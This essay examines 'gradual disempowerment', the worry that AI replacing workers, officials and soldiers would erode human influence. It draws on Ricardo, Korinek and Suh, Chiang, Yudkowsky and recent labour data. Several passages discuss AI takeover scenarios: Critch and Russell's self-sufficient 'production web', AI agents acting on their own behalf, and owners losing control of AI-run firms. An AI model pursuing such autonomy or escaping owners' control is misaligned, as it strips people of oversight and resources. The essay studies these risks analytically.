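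Duvenaud is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic that tested models for alignment. He told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours that democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and economies. He gives little credit to moral progress. He thinks Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and he expects AI to change that. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said.

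One of Duvenaud's examples is freedom of movement. Governments have had to let people travel without asking permission because otherwise nobody would get to work, and that reason disappears if there is no work. Protest also becomes harder for governments to tolerate. Most people today have jobs and cannot block roads all day, but if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, Duvenaud thinks a state that still allowed today's methods of protest would collapse. Governments would therefore restrict those methods. Wiblin suggested that people would then lose their political freedom because they had become such effective activists, and Duvenaud agreed.

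The example of protest fits the continuation view better than his own view. If he is right, governments would start restricting people when a third of them were idle, long before AI had made everyone redundant. His history of democracy also describes a change of degree, with states giving people more say as they came to need them more. He and his co-author both seem to describe a known cause that AI strengthens. They disagree about whether the most important effects come while AI is still replacing people or only once it has replaced nearly everyone.

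If gradual disempowerment continues an old trend, the older theorists have a strong claim to the argument, but evidence from advertising, lobbying and finance bears directly on it, as do the remedies people have already tried there. If the important change comes when people are redundant, the argument is much more original, but its supporters have to extrapolate from partial cases.

Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70% to 80%. He thinks the most likely route is that gradual disempowerment begins, but an AI takeover happens before it is complete. He expects most people to be better off at first, and possibly for a long time, with cheaper goods and better services. The frightening part comes later, when the machine economy has grown so large that people have to compete with it for land or energy. Wiblin asked why people who own the machines couldn't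 live off the proceeds. Duvenaud answered that they would be very vulnerable, like a head of state who no longer understands or runs anything, but that he had no conclusive argument that they couldn't keep a small share forever.

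## Whether corporations and markets are already superhuman optimizers

Companies were chasing profit at people's expense long before anyone built a capable AI. Some critics conclude that corporations are already what AI safety researchers fear. These researchers use "optimizer" for anything that steers outcomes toward a goal, such as a firm seeking profit or an AI pursuing its objective. If corporations and markets are already more powerful optimizers than any person, AI may only add to a familiar cause of harm.

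### Corporations as slow AI

The best-known version of this criticism is *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. He was responding to Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and improves itself until it covers the Earth in strawberry fields, wiping out humanity as a side effect. Chiang thought technologists found this plausible because they already knew start-ups that behaved similarly, trying to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and end up with a monopoly.

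Chiang thought the strawberry AI and corporations both lack insight, the ordinary adult ability to stop and ask whether one's plan is a good idea. He conceded that corporations "don't operate autonomously" and that the people in charge presumably have insight, but argued that capitalism does not reward them for using it. One of his examples was Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the repayments from their earnings.

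That same month, the novelist Charles Stross described corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He said a company must bring in revenue or fail, whatever it officially makes, and sometimes its managers find it easier to change the world around them than to improve the product. Car companies, for example, lobbied for laws that suited cars, and towns spread out in ways that buses and trams serve badly. The writer Cory Doctorow, reporting on the talk for Boing Boing (2017), said he agreed with Chiang and Stross.

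Stross also made a point much closer to gradual disempowerment. He said that corporations relied entirely on human employees for their first century and a half, but now keep each person only while that person does the job more efficiently than software. Kulveit and colleagues described the same pressure seven years later. Stross mentioned it in passing and did not work out what people would lose if software replaced them, so in Merton's terms he anticipated the argument.

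The comparison goes back at least to 1950, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Wiener worried about machines that learn and make decisions, because nothing guarantees that they will decide as people would. He compared them to the monkey's paw in a story by W. W. Jacobs, in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation after factory machinery kills their son. He extended the warning to government bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations, which he called "machines of flesh and blood", because he thought it hardly matters that people are alive if an organisation uses them as cogs and levers.

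Wiener's work is a clear precedent for treating AI and large organisations as the same kind of hazard. But the machines he describes still rely on people to function, as do Ellul's.

AI safety researchers can hardly have overlooked the comparison, because people in their own circles made it too. *The UFAI among us*, a LessWrong post about "unfriendly AI", told readers that they probably already belonged to one. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), on his blog Slate Star Codex, went further and considered what would happen if people automated corporations themselves as well as their workers. Dominic Leggett, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued in 2021 that the dangerous superintelligence may already exist as corporate capitalism.

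### What a resemblance can prove

Alexander answered Chiang in January 2018, in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that corporations and superintelligent AI share an important trait, since both are nonhuman optimizers that can have information about what people value without acting on it. Facebook's employees, for example, know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

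Alexander objected to the conclusion Chiang drew from the resemblance. He argued that a fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. He also rejected Chiang's suggestion that technologists were projecting their own ruthlessness onto machines. Alexander, a psychiatrist, warned that anyone can invent such an explanation for any belief. He added that the worry started with people like Bostrom, a professor at Oxford, and not in Silicon Valley. The mathematician Olle Häggström agreed with him in *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018), calling it a non sequitur to conclude that only capitalism is dangerous because only capitalism exists so far.

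Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One, writing as komponisto, said that Chiang was using the fear of AI to criticise capitalism. Comparing AI to capitalism could make AI look safe only if capitalism were safe, and Chiang believed the opposite. This fairly describes most of the essay. But Chiang also wrote that technologists' fears need not reflect a real threat and that nobody needs to worry about Google's DeepMind research division, and Alexander was entitled to answer those claims.

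Another reader, Sniffnoy, complained that Alexander had given no direct reason to think AI dangerous. Alexander replied that he would answer a direct argument when Chiang made one, and linked to a long FAQ he had written elsewhere. Sniffnoy then pointed to a direct argument in Chiang's essay, that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it might as well be a kindly genie or a mathematician who only proves theorems. A third reader responded that if a superintelligence could take any form, there is no reason to expect most forms to be safe.

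Chiang later addressed AI directly. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he examined the assumptions behind an "intelligence explosion", in which AI programs design better and better versions of themselves, and found them implausible. His argument would be a good reason to worry less about the strawberry AI, but it is much weaker against gradual disempowerment, which requires only that firms and governments find AI more useful than human staff.

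Both sides of the 2018 argument had sudden catastrophe in mind. Chiang's comparison between corporations and AI supports the case for structural risk more than it undermines it, because Kulveit and colleagues also say that some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. Chiang, Stross and Wiener deserve the credit for that part of the argument. Anything new in the structural risk argument has to come from a difference between a company made up of people and one made up of AI systems.

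### What a company cannot do because it consists of people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, argues in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that a company is far better than any individual at work that people can divide up. Boeing can design a much better airliner than its best engineer could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have hired a very strong player, and its other employees would not have helped that player much. Similarly, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large crowd of people voting on moves over the internet.

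Yudkowsky thinks business strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, so companies are often worse at it than their smartest employee. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, makes a similar distinction using Bostrom's categories. It says companies come closest to "collective" superintelligence, which comes from combining many minds rather than from thinking faster or better.

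A simplified model shows why extra staff help so little with strategy. Suppose every employee suggests one plan, the plans' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and managers always pick the best. With ten employees, the best plan scores about 131 on average. With a hundred it scores about 150, and with a thousand about 165. Each tenfold increase in staff raises the best score by less than the one before. Real companies do worse, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers don't always recognise the best one.

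Companies also lose information. *The UFAI among us* observes that they are good at passing it down a hierarchy and poor at passing it up. They cannot think faster than their employees or redesign their employees' brains.

Employees' own interests also limit how far a company pursues profit. Yudkowsky points out that an executive may give up company profit for fear of personal prosecution. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, most of the gain would go to people other than those who risked prison. Even a tobacco company's employees would refuse to carry out a plan that would kill them.

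Employees can also check a corporation by leaking its documents. A paralegal at a firm working for the lawyers of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson copied thousands of pages of the company's files, which reached a professor in California in 1994. The files showed that the company's general counsel had called nicotine addictive in 1963. An AI doing the paralegal's work might not have copied them. But the leak came about thirty years after he said this, so leaks were a weak safeguard even when people did every job.

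Yudkowsky contrasts the company with a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips. In his account it would be free of these limits:

- It could run much faster than a human brain.
- It could improve its own basic methods of thinking.
- It could put more computing power into one large mind, where a company has to hire more people and get them to talk to each other.
- It could run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.
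- It would have no staff with lives and consciences of their own.

The paperclip maximizer is a single machine with a single goal, whereas gradual disempowerment involves many AI systems working for rival owners. These systems could still be fast and easy to copy, because they are software. Perfect cooperation is much less certain, since two copies with different instructions might work against each other. AI workers might also refuse some orders, because AI companies train their models to turn down some requests. But what they refused would depend on the developers' choices, whereas human employees, soldiers and officials can refuse orders that nobody foresaw, for reasons their superiors dislike.

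Together, these differences make a good case that AI could remove a limit on companies that Chiang and Stross took for granted. Stross noticed that companies were replacing their staff, but a company that replaced all of them would no longer be a slow AI. How far this replacement has gone depends on what AI systems can do, the point on which some social scientists most disagree with Yudkowsky.

### Large models as social technologies

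Yudkowsky's comparison assumes that AI systems are agents, which perceive the world, form goals and act on them. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think the large models behind today's chatbots should be compared to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies instead. A market price compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, official statistics reduce a population to a few categories, and a large model compresses an enormous body of human text. All three are useful even though they leave out a great deal.

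On this account, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into the training data. The chatbot looks like an agent because people find it easier to think about characters than about systems. They also talk about markets and states as if they were characters.

Farrell and colleagues are unusual in this debate because they openly connect AI to older social theory. They credit Max Weber with the worry that markets and bureaucracies would make life more uniform, and suggest that large models might make it even more so.

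They also concede that people can now do things with a whole body of culture that were never practical before, such as turning ornate prose into plain language on request or searching for patterns no individual could see. They think the effects might be as large as those of print. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day have the abilities of an agent. But in March 2025 they thought all such systems were very far from that, and that more data and computing power would not get large models there. They expected the models to be least accurate in situations rare or missing in their training data.

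Even if large models belong with markets and bureaucracies, they depend less on people's continued participation, which matters for human influence. A market needs people to keep trading and a bureaucracy needs officials to come to work, but a large model relies on what people have already written. People whose job applications are in the training data can no longer withhold them. They could withhold new writing, which might matter if developers need it to keep their models up to date, but a finished model will go on working without it.

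New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) quotes an August 2025 post in which Farrell was confident enough to remark that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was playing down talk of artificial general intelligence. A year later OpenAI provided a much better test of what the models could do.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a proof that the speed can grow without limit when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

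About 10,000 AI agents, all running on a model that OpenAI had not released, worked on the Navier–Stokes problem at once. They found the proof in about 88 hours. Writing it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or more than eight a second, and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and produce. That is an average of 13 million tokens each, or very roughly ten million words. A fast typist who never stopped would type about 420,000 words in 88 hours.

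No company could have organised people the way OpenAI organised the agents that produced the Navier–Stokes result. Nearly 100 agents had first solved a related problem about fluids without friction. This made Navier–Stokes look promising, so OpenAI's staff took agents off the other prize problems and gave them the new result to work from. Mathematicians would need months or years of study to change fields like that, and some would refuse. When a better-trained version of the model became available partway through, OpenAI moved the agents onto it, which was like replacing every employee with a cleverer one in the middle of a project.

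That replacement probably mattered more than the number of agents. In the model of employees suggesting plans, increasing the number of employees from a thousand to ten thousand raises the best score only from 165 to 177. The gain would be smaller for copies of one AI, because their ideas are likely to be similar. A better AI raises the quality of every suggestion.

The agents still had some of the limits of a human organisation. They worked in separate groups and communicated only within their own group, so one group could miss what another had found. To address this, OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to the others. This arrangement looks more like a well-run research department than the single large mind that Yudkowsky imagined.

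The episode also shows some of the usual weaknesses of human organisations. OpenAI began the work on 1 September because of rumours, which it later traced to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an employee of its rival Anthropic. They had been working on related problems using several AI models. A dispute over credit followed. OpenAI says it saw none of their work before they published it, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

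People also supplied the central idea. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Madrid. The two mathematicians built flows from infinitely many layers that were each well behaved but together produced a breakdown. The outside force they needed was too rough to meet the terms of the prize, and the AI systems found a way to make it smooth. Scientific American notes that most experts leave the force out when they state the problem because they assumed it made no difference.

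OpenAI's staff chose the problems, wrote the first prompts, told different groups to try for a proof or a disproof, and decided when to move agents between problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives told reporters the effort cost "millions of dollars". People still had to confirm that the statement checked in Lean was the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

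So people were still necessary, but very few of them could have stopped the work. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could not withdraw an idea they had already published. Nobody had to persuade 10,000 mathematicians to take part, and the people who could have called the project off were mostly OpenAI's managers and the staff running it. At least for now, that fits the worry that AI will concentrate power among a few people better than the worry that everyone will lose it.

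The result counts against two claims that Farrell and colleagues made in 2025. The solution to a problem open for about ninety years was not in the training data, and finding it took days of planning, coordination and tool use. Farrell and colleagues could answer that the agents recombined human ideas, which is what they say a cultural technology does. But mathematicians also build on each other's ideas, and nobody takes this as evidence that mathematicians are not agents. A better defence is that people set the agents' goals. That is true, but it describes how OpenAI chose to use the agents and may not be a limit on what they can do.

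Their scepticism about truth holds up better. They wrote that large models invent things because the models have no conception of truth and falsity. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can reject a false proof however convincing it sounds, but most corporate and government work has no such check. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, and neither a calculation nor ten thousand AI agents could have proved that it had struck the right balance. A government can still hand such a decision to an AI, and people who objected to the AI's choice would then find it hard to show that it was wrong.

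## Whether an economy can do without human workers

OpenAI paid no wages to the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, so they had nothing to spend. People earn wages because employers need them, and by spending those wages they influence what an economy produces, without anyone having to grant them that influence.

Kulveit and colleagues use two US figures to show how large this influence is. About 60% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The figures overlap because one breaks down GDP by who receives the money and the other by who spends it. Consumers can spend more than workers earn because some also have dividends, pensions or loans.

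Kulveit and colleagues overstate slightly when they add that labour's share has stayed remarkably stable for over a century. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics series for businesses outside farming, it has dropped by several percentage points since 2000. Most of the drop came before AI could do much office work, so a falling labour share is not by itself a sign of AI.

### A small share of a large economy

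Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them. AI then raises output to 1,000, while labour's share falls from 60% to 5%. Workers now earn 50, which makes them a sixth poorer if prices and the number of workers stay the same, while everyone else's income has risen from 40 to 950. Workers could once have outbid everyone else for land that could hold either their flats or a data centre, but now they would be far outbid.

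Owning capital would change the result. If the workers also owned a fifth of the machines, land and buildings, they would receive a fifth of the income that does not go to wages. Their total income would rise from 68 to 240, about three and a half times as much, but their share of all income would still fall from 68% to 24%. The workers might be quite pleased with this outcome, even though it is a form of relative disempowerment.

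Transfers could also help workers who own nothing. To restore their old income of 60, a government would have to pass on 10 of the 950 units that now go to owners, or about 1%. To restore their old share of 60%, it would have to pass on 550, or 58%. Keeping people comfortable would therefore take a much smaller transfer than preserving their influence. The forum post *by default capital will matter more than ever after agi* similarly argues that sufficiently strong AI would create enough wealth for governments to pay everyone a basic income, so material want is not the main risk. That may be right, but recipients would depend on whoever decides whether to keep paying, and a state that no longer taxes their wages has less reason to pay them.

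### Why earlier machines left people with work

Economists have argued for more than two centuries about whether machines can make workers redundant. In 1821 the Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch imagined an invention that let a tenth of the workers make the same quantity of cotton goods and cut the price by nine tenths. As Ishii (2018) recounts in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, McCulloch denied that the other nine tenths would stay unemployed. He argued that people would either buy far more cotton goods at the lower price or spend the savings on something else, whose makers would have to hire more workers.

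McCulloch was roughly right about the number of jobs, though often wrong about how easily displaced people moved into them. But his argument works only if the new spending creates work that people can do better or more cheaply than machines. Kulveit and colleagues think that condition could fail with AI. They argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move into more complex work. Someone using a calculator still had to understand which sum to do. AI can increasingly do that part as well, and it may be able to do new kinds of jobs too.

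Kulveit and colleagues describe this as replacing workers, where earlier machines replaced tasks. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because a machine replaces a worker once it can do every task that anyone would pay that worker to do. Whether AI is different in kind from earlier machines therefore depends on how much paid work it leaves for people, and studying looms and calculators can't settle that.

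David Ricardo, the most influential English economist of the day, once agreed with McCulloch that machinery would not hurt workers for long. According to the editorial notes in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo, Vol. 8*, Ricardo had talked McCulloch out of his doubts about machinery, and McCulloch published his new opinion just as Ricardo was abandoning it.

Ricardo explained his change of mind in a chapter he added in 1821 to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He imagined a capitalist with £20,000, of which £13,000 pays wages each year. The workers normally produce £15,000 of food and necessaries a year. One year, half of them build a machine worth £7,500 instead, and the other half produce £7,500 of food and necessaries. After taking his usual £2,000 profit, the capitalist has only £5,500 left to pay wages the next year. His profit is unchanged, so he has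 no reason to mind employing fewer than half as many people. Ricardo concluded that workers who feared machinery were not simply prejudiced or mistaken.

Ricardo did not expect the harm to workers to last. He thought cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and eventually use the savings to hire again. He also warned against discouraging machinery, because capital would then move abroad and employ nobody at home. That is close to the competitive pressure in the AI argument. But he thought capital at home would always employ someone because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men".

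In a letter to McCulloch on 30 June 1821, Ricardo dropped that assumption. If machines could do all the work people do, he wrote, there would be no demand for labour, and only capitalists who could buy or hire a machine could consume anything. Ricardo described this loss of the labour bottleneck in two sentences, more than two hundred years before Kulveit and colleagues, but took the thought no further. In his scenario capitalists stayed in control, so in Merton's terms he anticipated the argument about wages but not the argument that people as a whole would lose control.

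Ricardo's chapter also describes a farmer who feeds horses with the food that used to support fifty of his hundred men, because the horses give him a better return. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, expecting human labour to become less important and then unnecessary, as farm horses had because of tractors.

In a letter of March 1820 that Ishii quotes, Ricardo argued that if a steam engine put men out of work, their wages would fall, and the next employer would find men cheaper than another engine. Lower wages did not save the jobs of horses. The economic historian Gregory Clark has pointed out that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. Leontief's comparison of workers to horses is a good guide to what happens to a creature protected only by its usefulness, but people also have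 property and votes, at least to begin with.

### How wages could collapse

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, put the replacement of workers into a very simple model, which appeared as a book chapter in 2018:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Output (Y) depends on capital (K), such as buildings and equipment, and on labour. Labour is the number of human workers (H) plus the number of machine workers (M), because the model treats them as perfect substitutes. If owners add machine workers but no other capital, more workers share the same equipment. Wages fall, and the owners of the equipment gain what the existing workforce loses.

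In the long run owners would add equipment too, which makes the result less grim. In a version where Y = K^0.4 × (H + M)^0.6, 100 people with 100 units of capital produce 100 and earn 60 of it. If owners add 900 machine workers and 900 units of capital, output rises to 1,000. The people still earn 60, because each worker has as much equipment as before, but their share of income falls to 6%. If owners add capital more slowly, so that 1,200 human and machine workers share about 761 units, output is again 1,000 but the 100 people earn only 50. This is the earlier example, where workers ended up a sixth poorer with 5% of all income.

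Real wages fall further if production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. Firms with growing numbers of machine workers bid up its price, and its owners eventually collect the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz think governments could tax those gains to compensate workers without harming production, since landowners can't respond by supplying less land.

Korinek and Stiglitz's last section is more speculative and much closer to gradual disempowerment. They consider AI systems that act on their own behalf because people do not or cannot assert ownership of them. These systems become cheaper to reproduce every year, while the cost of raising a child barely changes. The systems compete with humans for land and energy until many people decide they can't afford children, and the population shrinks. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest banning people from selling their share of scarce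 resources to AI systems, which would create a kind of human "reservation".

Two mainstream economists, one of them a Nobel laureate, had therefore described absolute disempowerment in the economy seven years before Kulveit and colleagues, who cite the paper. The closest precedent for this part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument comes from economics, not from the critics of technology they left out.

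Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what would happen to wages during the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. As machines move up the ranking, workers are left with fewer tasks, which lowers wages. But owners also accumulate capital, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which process is faster.

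In the model, labour stays scarce, and workers earn more than a machine would, as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where L is the amount of human labour and Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. If there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, workers lose this advantage when machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%. But the fall begins earlier. In a simulation with this much capital, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. From about 83% they drop by roughly 85%.

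So wages can collapse while a tenth of all tasks still need a person, which limits how much those remaining tasks can protect people. If machines do everything except run the power stations, the operators can bring the country to a halt, but everyone else is competing for their jobs. An extension of the model in which workers have different skills gives a similar result. A shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns more and more while most people's labour loses its value, and the superstars' leverage helps the majority only if the superstars choose to use it for them.

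Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | They keep rising, while output grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
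| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never the hardest ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year. The wage falls by nearly two thirds, from the roughly 1.4 units implied by the starting values to 0.5. In the bout-of-automation scenario, wages recover because there is a long tail of tasks that machines can't do, and capital eventually catches up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), in which Korinek summarises these results, stresses that wages can fall even if full automation never happens.

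Scarce resources make every scenario worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. After 25 years workers have lost their advantage over machines, even though machines never become able to do some tasks. Society could also choose to reserve some jobs for people, such as priests and judges. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep rising after machines were able to do everything.

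The model is much less informative about influence than about wages, because it contains a single typical household that does all the work and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, that household gets richer. Korinek and Suh's formula for saving implies that it would eventually consume only 44% of output and reinvest the rest, whereas American consumers now spend 70%. Consumer spending could therefore fall as a share of the economy even if people still controlled it, simply because the owners were saving more to earn high returns.

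### Firms that sell to each other

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, tell a story about how firms might manage without human customers. If they could, losing those customers would not necessarily stop firms from automating everybody's job.

In the story, software that advises managers gradually takes over the managers' jobs, and other software and robots take over nearly everyone else's. Fully automated companies can close deals faster, so they prefer to do business with each other, and companies that keep human staff fall behind. Eventually, automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing supply one another with everything they need. Critch and Russell call this a "production web".

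People benefit at first. Goods get cheaper, and most of those who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. But even board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only placating them. By the time the answer is clear, people rely on the companies for basic needs and can't easily shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

This is fiction, and no industry today is close to self-sufficient, but firms can be each other's customers. Suppose a mine and a robot factory have 100 robots between them, and after a year of production they have 110. If the firms reinvest everything, the number of robots doubles about every seven years without any sales to consumers.

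The story is weaker on ownership. Shareholders in real companies normally want dividends and can replace a board that refuses to pay. A production web could stop serving people only if its owners stopped demanding dividends or could no longer enforce payment.

The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky had a similar idea by 1905. He argued that capitalism could keep expanding with only one worker left to run all the machines, because the machines would mostly make more machines. Many Marxists of his time thought this was absurd, and Marx's own theory explains why.

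In that theory, human labour is the only source of new value. A machine passes on the value that went into making it and adds nothing, so a capitalist's profit has to come from workers who produce more value than they receive in wages. Marx applied this to automation in the "Fragment on Machines", a passage in his 1857–58 notebooks. He described a factory in which the machinery does the work and the person beside it is merely a "watchman and regulator". This closely resembles the AI argument, but Marx drew almost the opposite conclusion. He thought capitalists would keep reducing the labour their profit depends on until production for profit broke down, and that people could then use the time the machines had saved them.

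Marx predicted that capitalism could not survive full automation, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that the economy would keep running but people might not survive. Marx's account of workers losing control of the factory supports crediting him with part of their argument, but the rest contradicts his theory of value.

Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff made that revision in *Inhuman Power* (2019). They are Marxists, but they argue that a machine with general intelligence like a person's could in principle do what Marx meant by labour, and so produce profit. Capitalism could then go on without human beings. Their book came out two years before Critch first published the production web story, in a 2021 forum post, and it is the strongest evidence for the rediscovery charge in this part of the argument. But the mechanism in *Inhuman Power* is capital's pursuit of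 profit, whereas Kulveit and colleagues need only competition, which also operates between states.

### Whether owning the machines would be enough

Automation leaves Ricardo's capitalists well off, as it does the household in Korinek and Suh's model. But in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that human owners would lose control even if they started with all the capital and nobody took it by force.

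One reason is that the most valuable kind of capital changes. The landed aristocracy owned the main productive asset of their time, but the great industrial fortunes came from factories and railways. Millidge argues that investors today can't avoid this mistake simply by buying a small piece of everything, because most growth in such periods comes from new firms, and outsiders can't buy into all of them. As a recent example, Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that American retirement accounts had no direct way to invest in the AI company xAI, but the sultan of Oman did.

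Shareholders know much less about a company than its managers do, so if AI systems managed companies, people might lose practical control long before they lost legal ownership.

Millidge argues that growth can dilute the original owners. If they miss even 1% of the value created in each round of growth, and the newcomers who capture it reinvest, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically. This is true, but the rate matters a great deal. An owner who loses 1% of his share per round still has about half of it after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners today probably capture less than half of new value, and an owner who loses half his share per round has less than 1% of it left after seven.

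But the gains that existing owners miss today go to other people. For humanity's share to shrink, AI systems would have to own property or run companies that nobody really controlled. Millidge concedes there is little direct economic incentive to build AI agents independent of people. He expects them to come from mistakes, malice, or companies slowly giving their systems more autonomy. He doesn't expect poverty, at least for a long time. He thinks people may be much richer than today even as their share of the economy approaches zero over decades or even centuries.

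Readers of the version on LessWrong, *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, argued about the aristocrats. One said the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich. Another asked about the French royals and the Qing dynasty, and said that people notice only the royals who survived.

Another reader raised a better objection. People with AI systems that reliably served them and were as capable as any others would be like aristocrats with their own share of the industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Such aristocrats would probably have kept most of their wealth. The economics seems right to me, and it poses a problem for claims that the risk is new.

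The idea that workers lose their income has precedents going back to Ricardo. The idea that human owners also lose control of the economy is newer, but it assumes either that AI systems don't reliably serve their owners or that owners stop supervising them. AI safety researchers have always worked on the first of these problems.

### What employers have done so far

The best evidence on whether AI can replace workers, rather than just help them, comes from tests on whole pieces of paid work. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete, and counted how often the agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable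 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also leading models, scored about 21%.

An AI can be worth trying even if it often fails. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, and having an AI try it first and somebody check the result costs $30. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the AI first costs $225 on average, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it costs about $147, and the freelancer loses about two jobs in five. With these invented prices, the AI becomes worth trying once its success rate passes 15%, so demand for freelancers could drop suddenly after years in which AI made no difference to them.

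But freelance projects are probably easier to hand over to AI than most jobs, because somebody has already written down what the client wants and there is a finished product to judge. Many employees spend much of their time working out what is wanted. Even on the freelance projects, the best model failed more often than it succeeded.

Employment figures show much less change than the Remote Labor Index. In August 2026, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-old Americans in jobs where AI can do the most work was 19% below that of their peers in jobs where it can do less. Yet the title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

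The Banque de France made a similar comparison in *Generative AI* (October 2026). It found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by the news site Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

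The American and French results are consistent with firms keeping their experienced staff and using AI in place of new recruits. An ordinary slowdown can produce the same results, since firms usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs helps to separate the two explanations, but it can't show whether displaced people found equally good work elsewhere, which is what McCulloch's argument depends on. So far these studies are compatible with his argument, and they fall far short of showing that an economy can do without workers.

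They are not strong evidence against the possibility either. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so for the first few years a statistician would have trouble distinguishing the scenario from business as usual.

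## Whether a state can do without soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Even if an economy could run without human workers, a government would still need taxpayers to fund it, soldiers and police to defend it, and officials to carry out its decisions. Any of them can refuse, so a ruler who ignores what they want takes a risk.

### Why rulers need the people they rule

The French writer Étienne de La Boétie wrote *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* as a student, in about 1552. He asked how one tyrant with only two eyes and two hands can oppress a million people. He answered that the tyrant borrows his subjects' eyes to spy on them and their arms to beat them, so they can defeat him without fighting if they "resolve to serve no more."

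La Boétie also explained why people keep serving a tyrant. The tyrant has five or six favourites, six hundred people profit under them, and those six hundred give offices to six thousand more. The chain continues until millions have a stake in the tyranny. But the tyrant has to share what he takes, and he still isn't safe. According to La Boétie, more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards.

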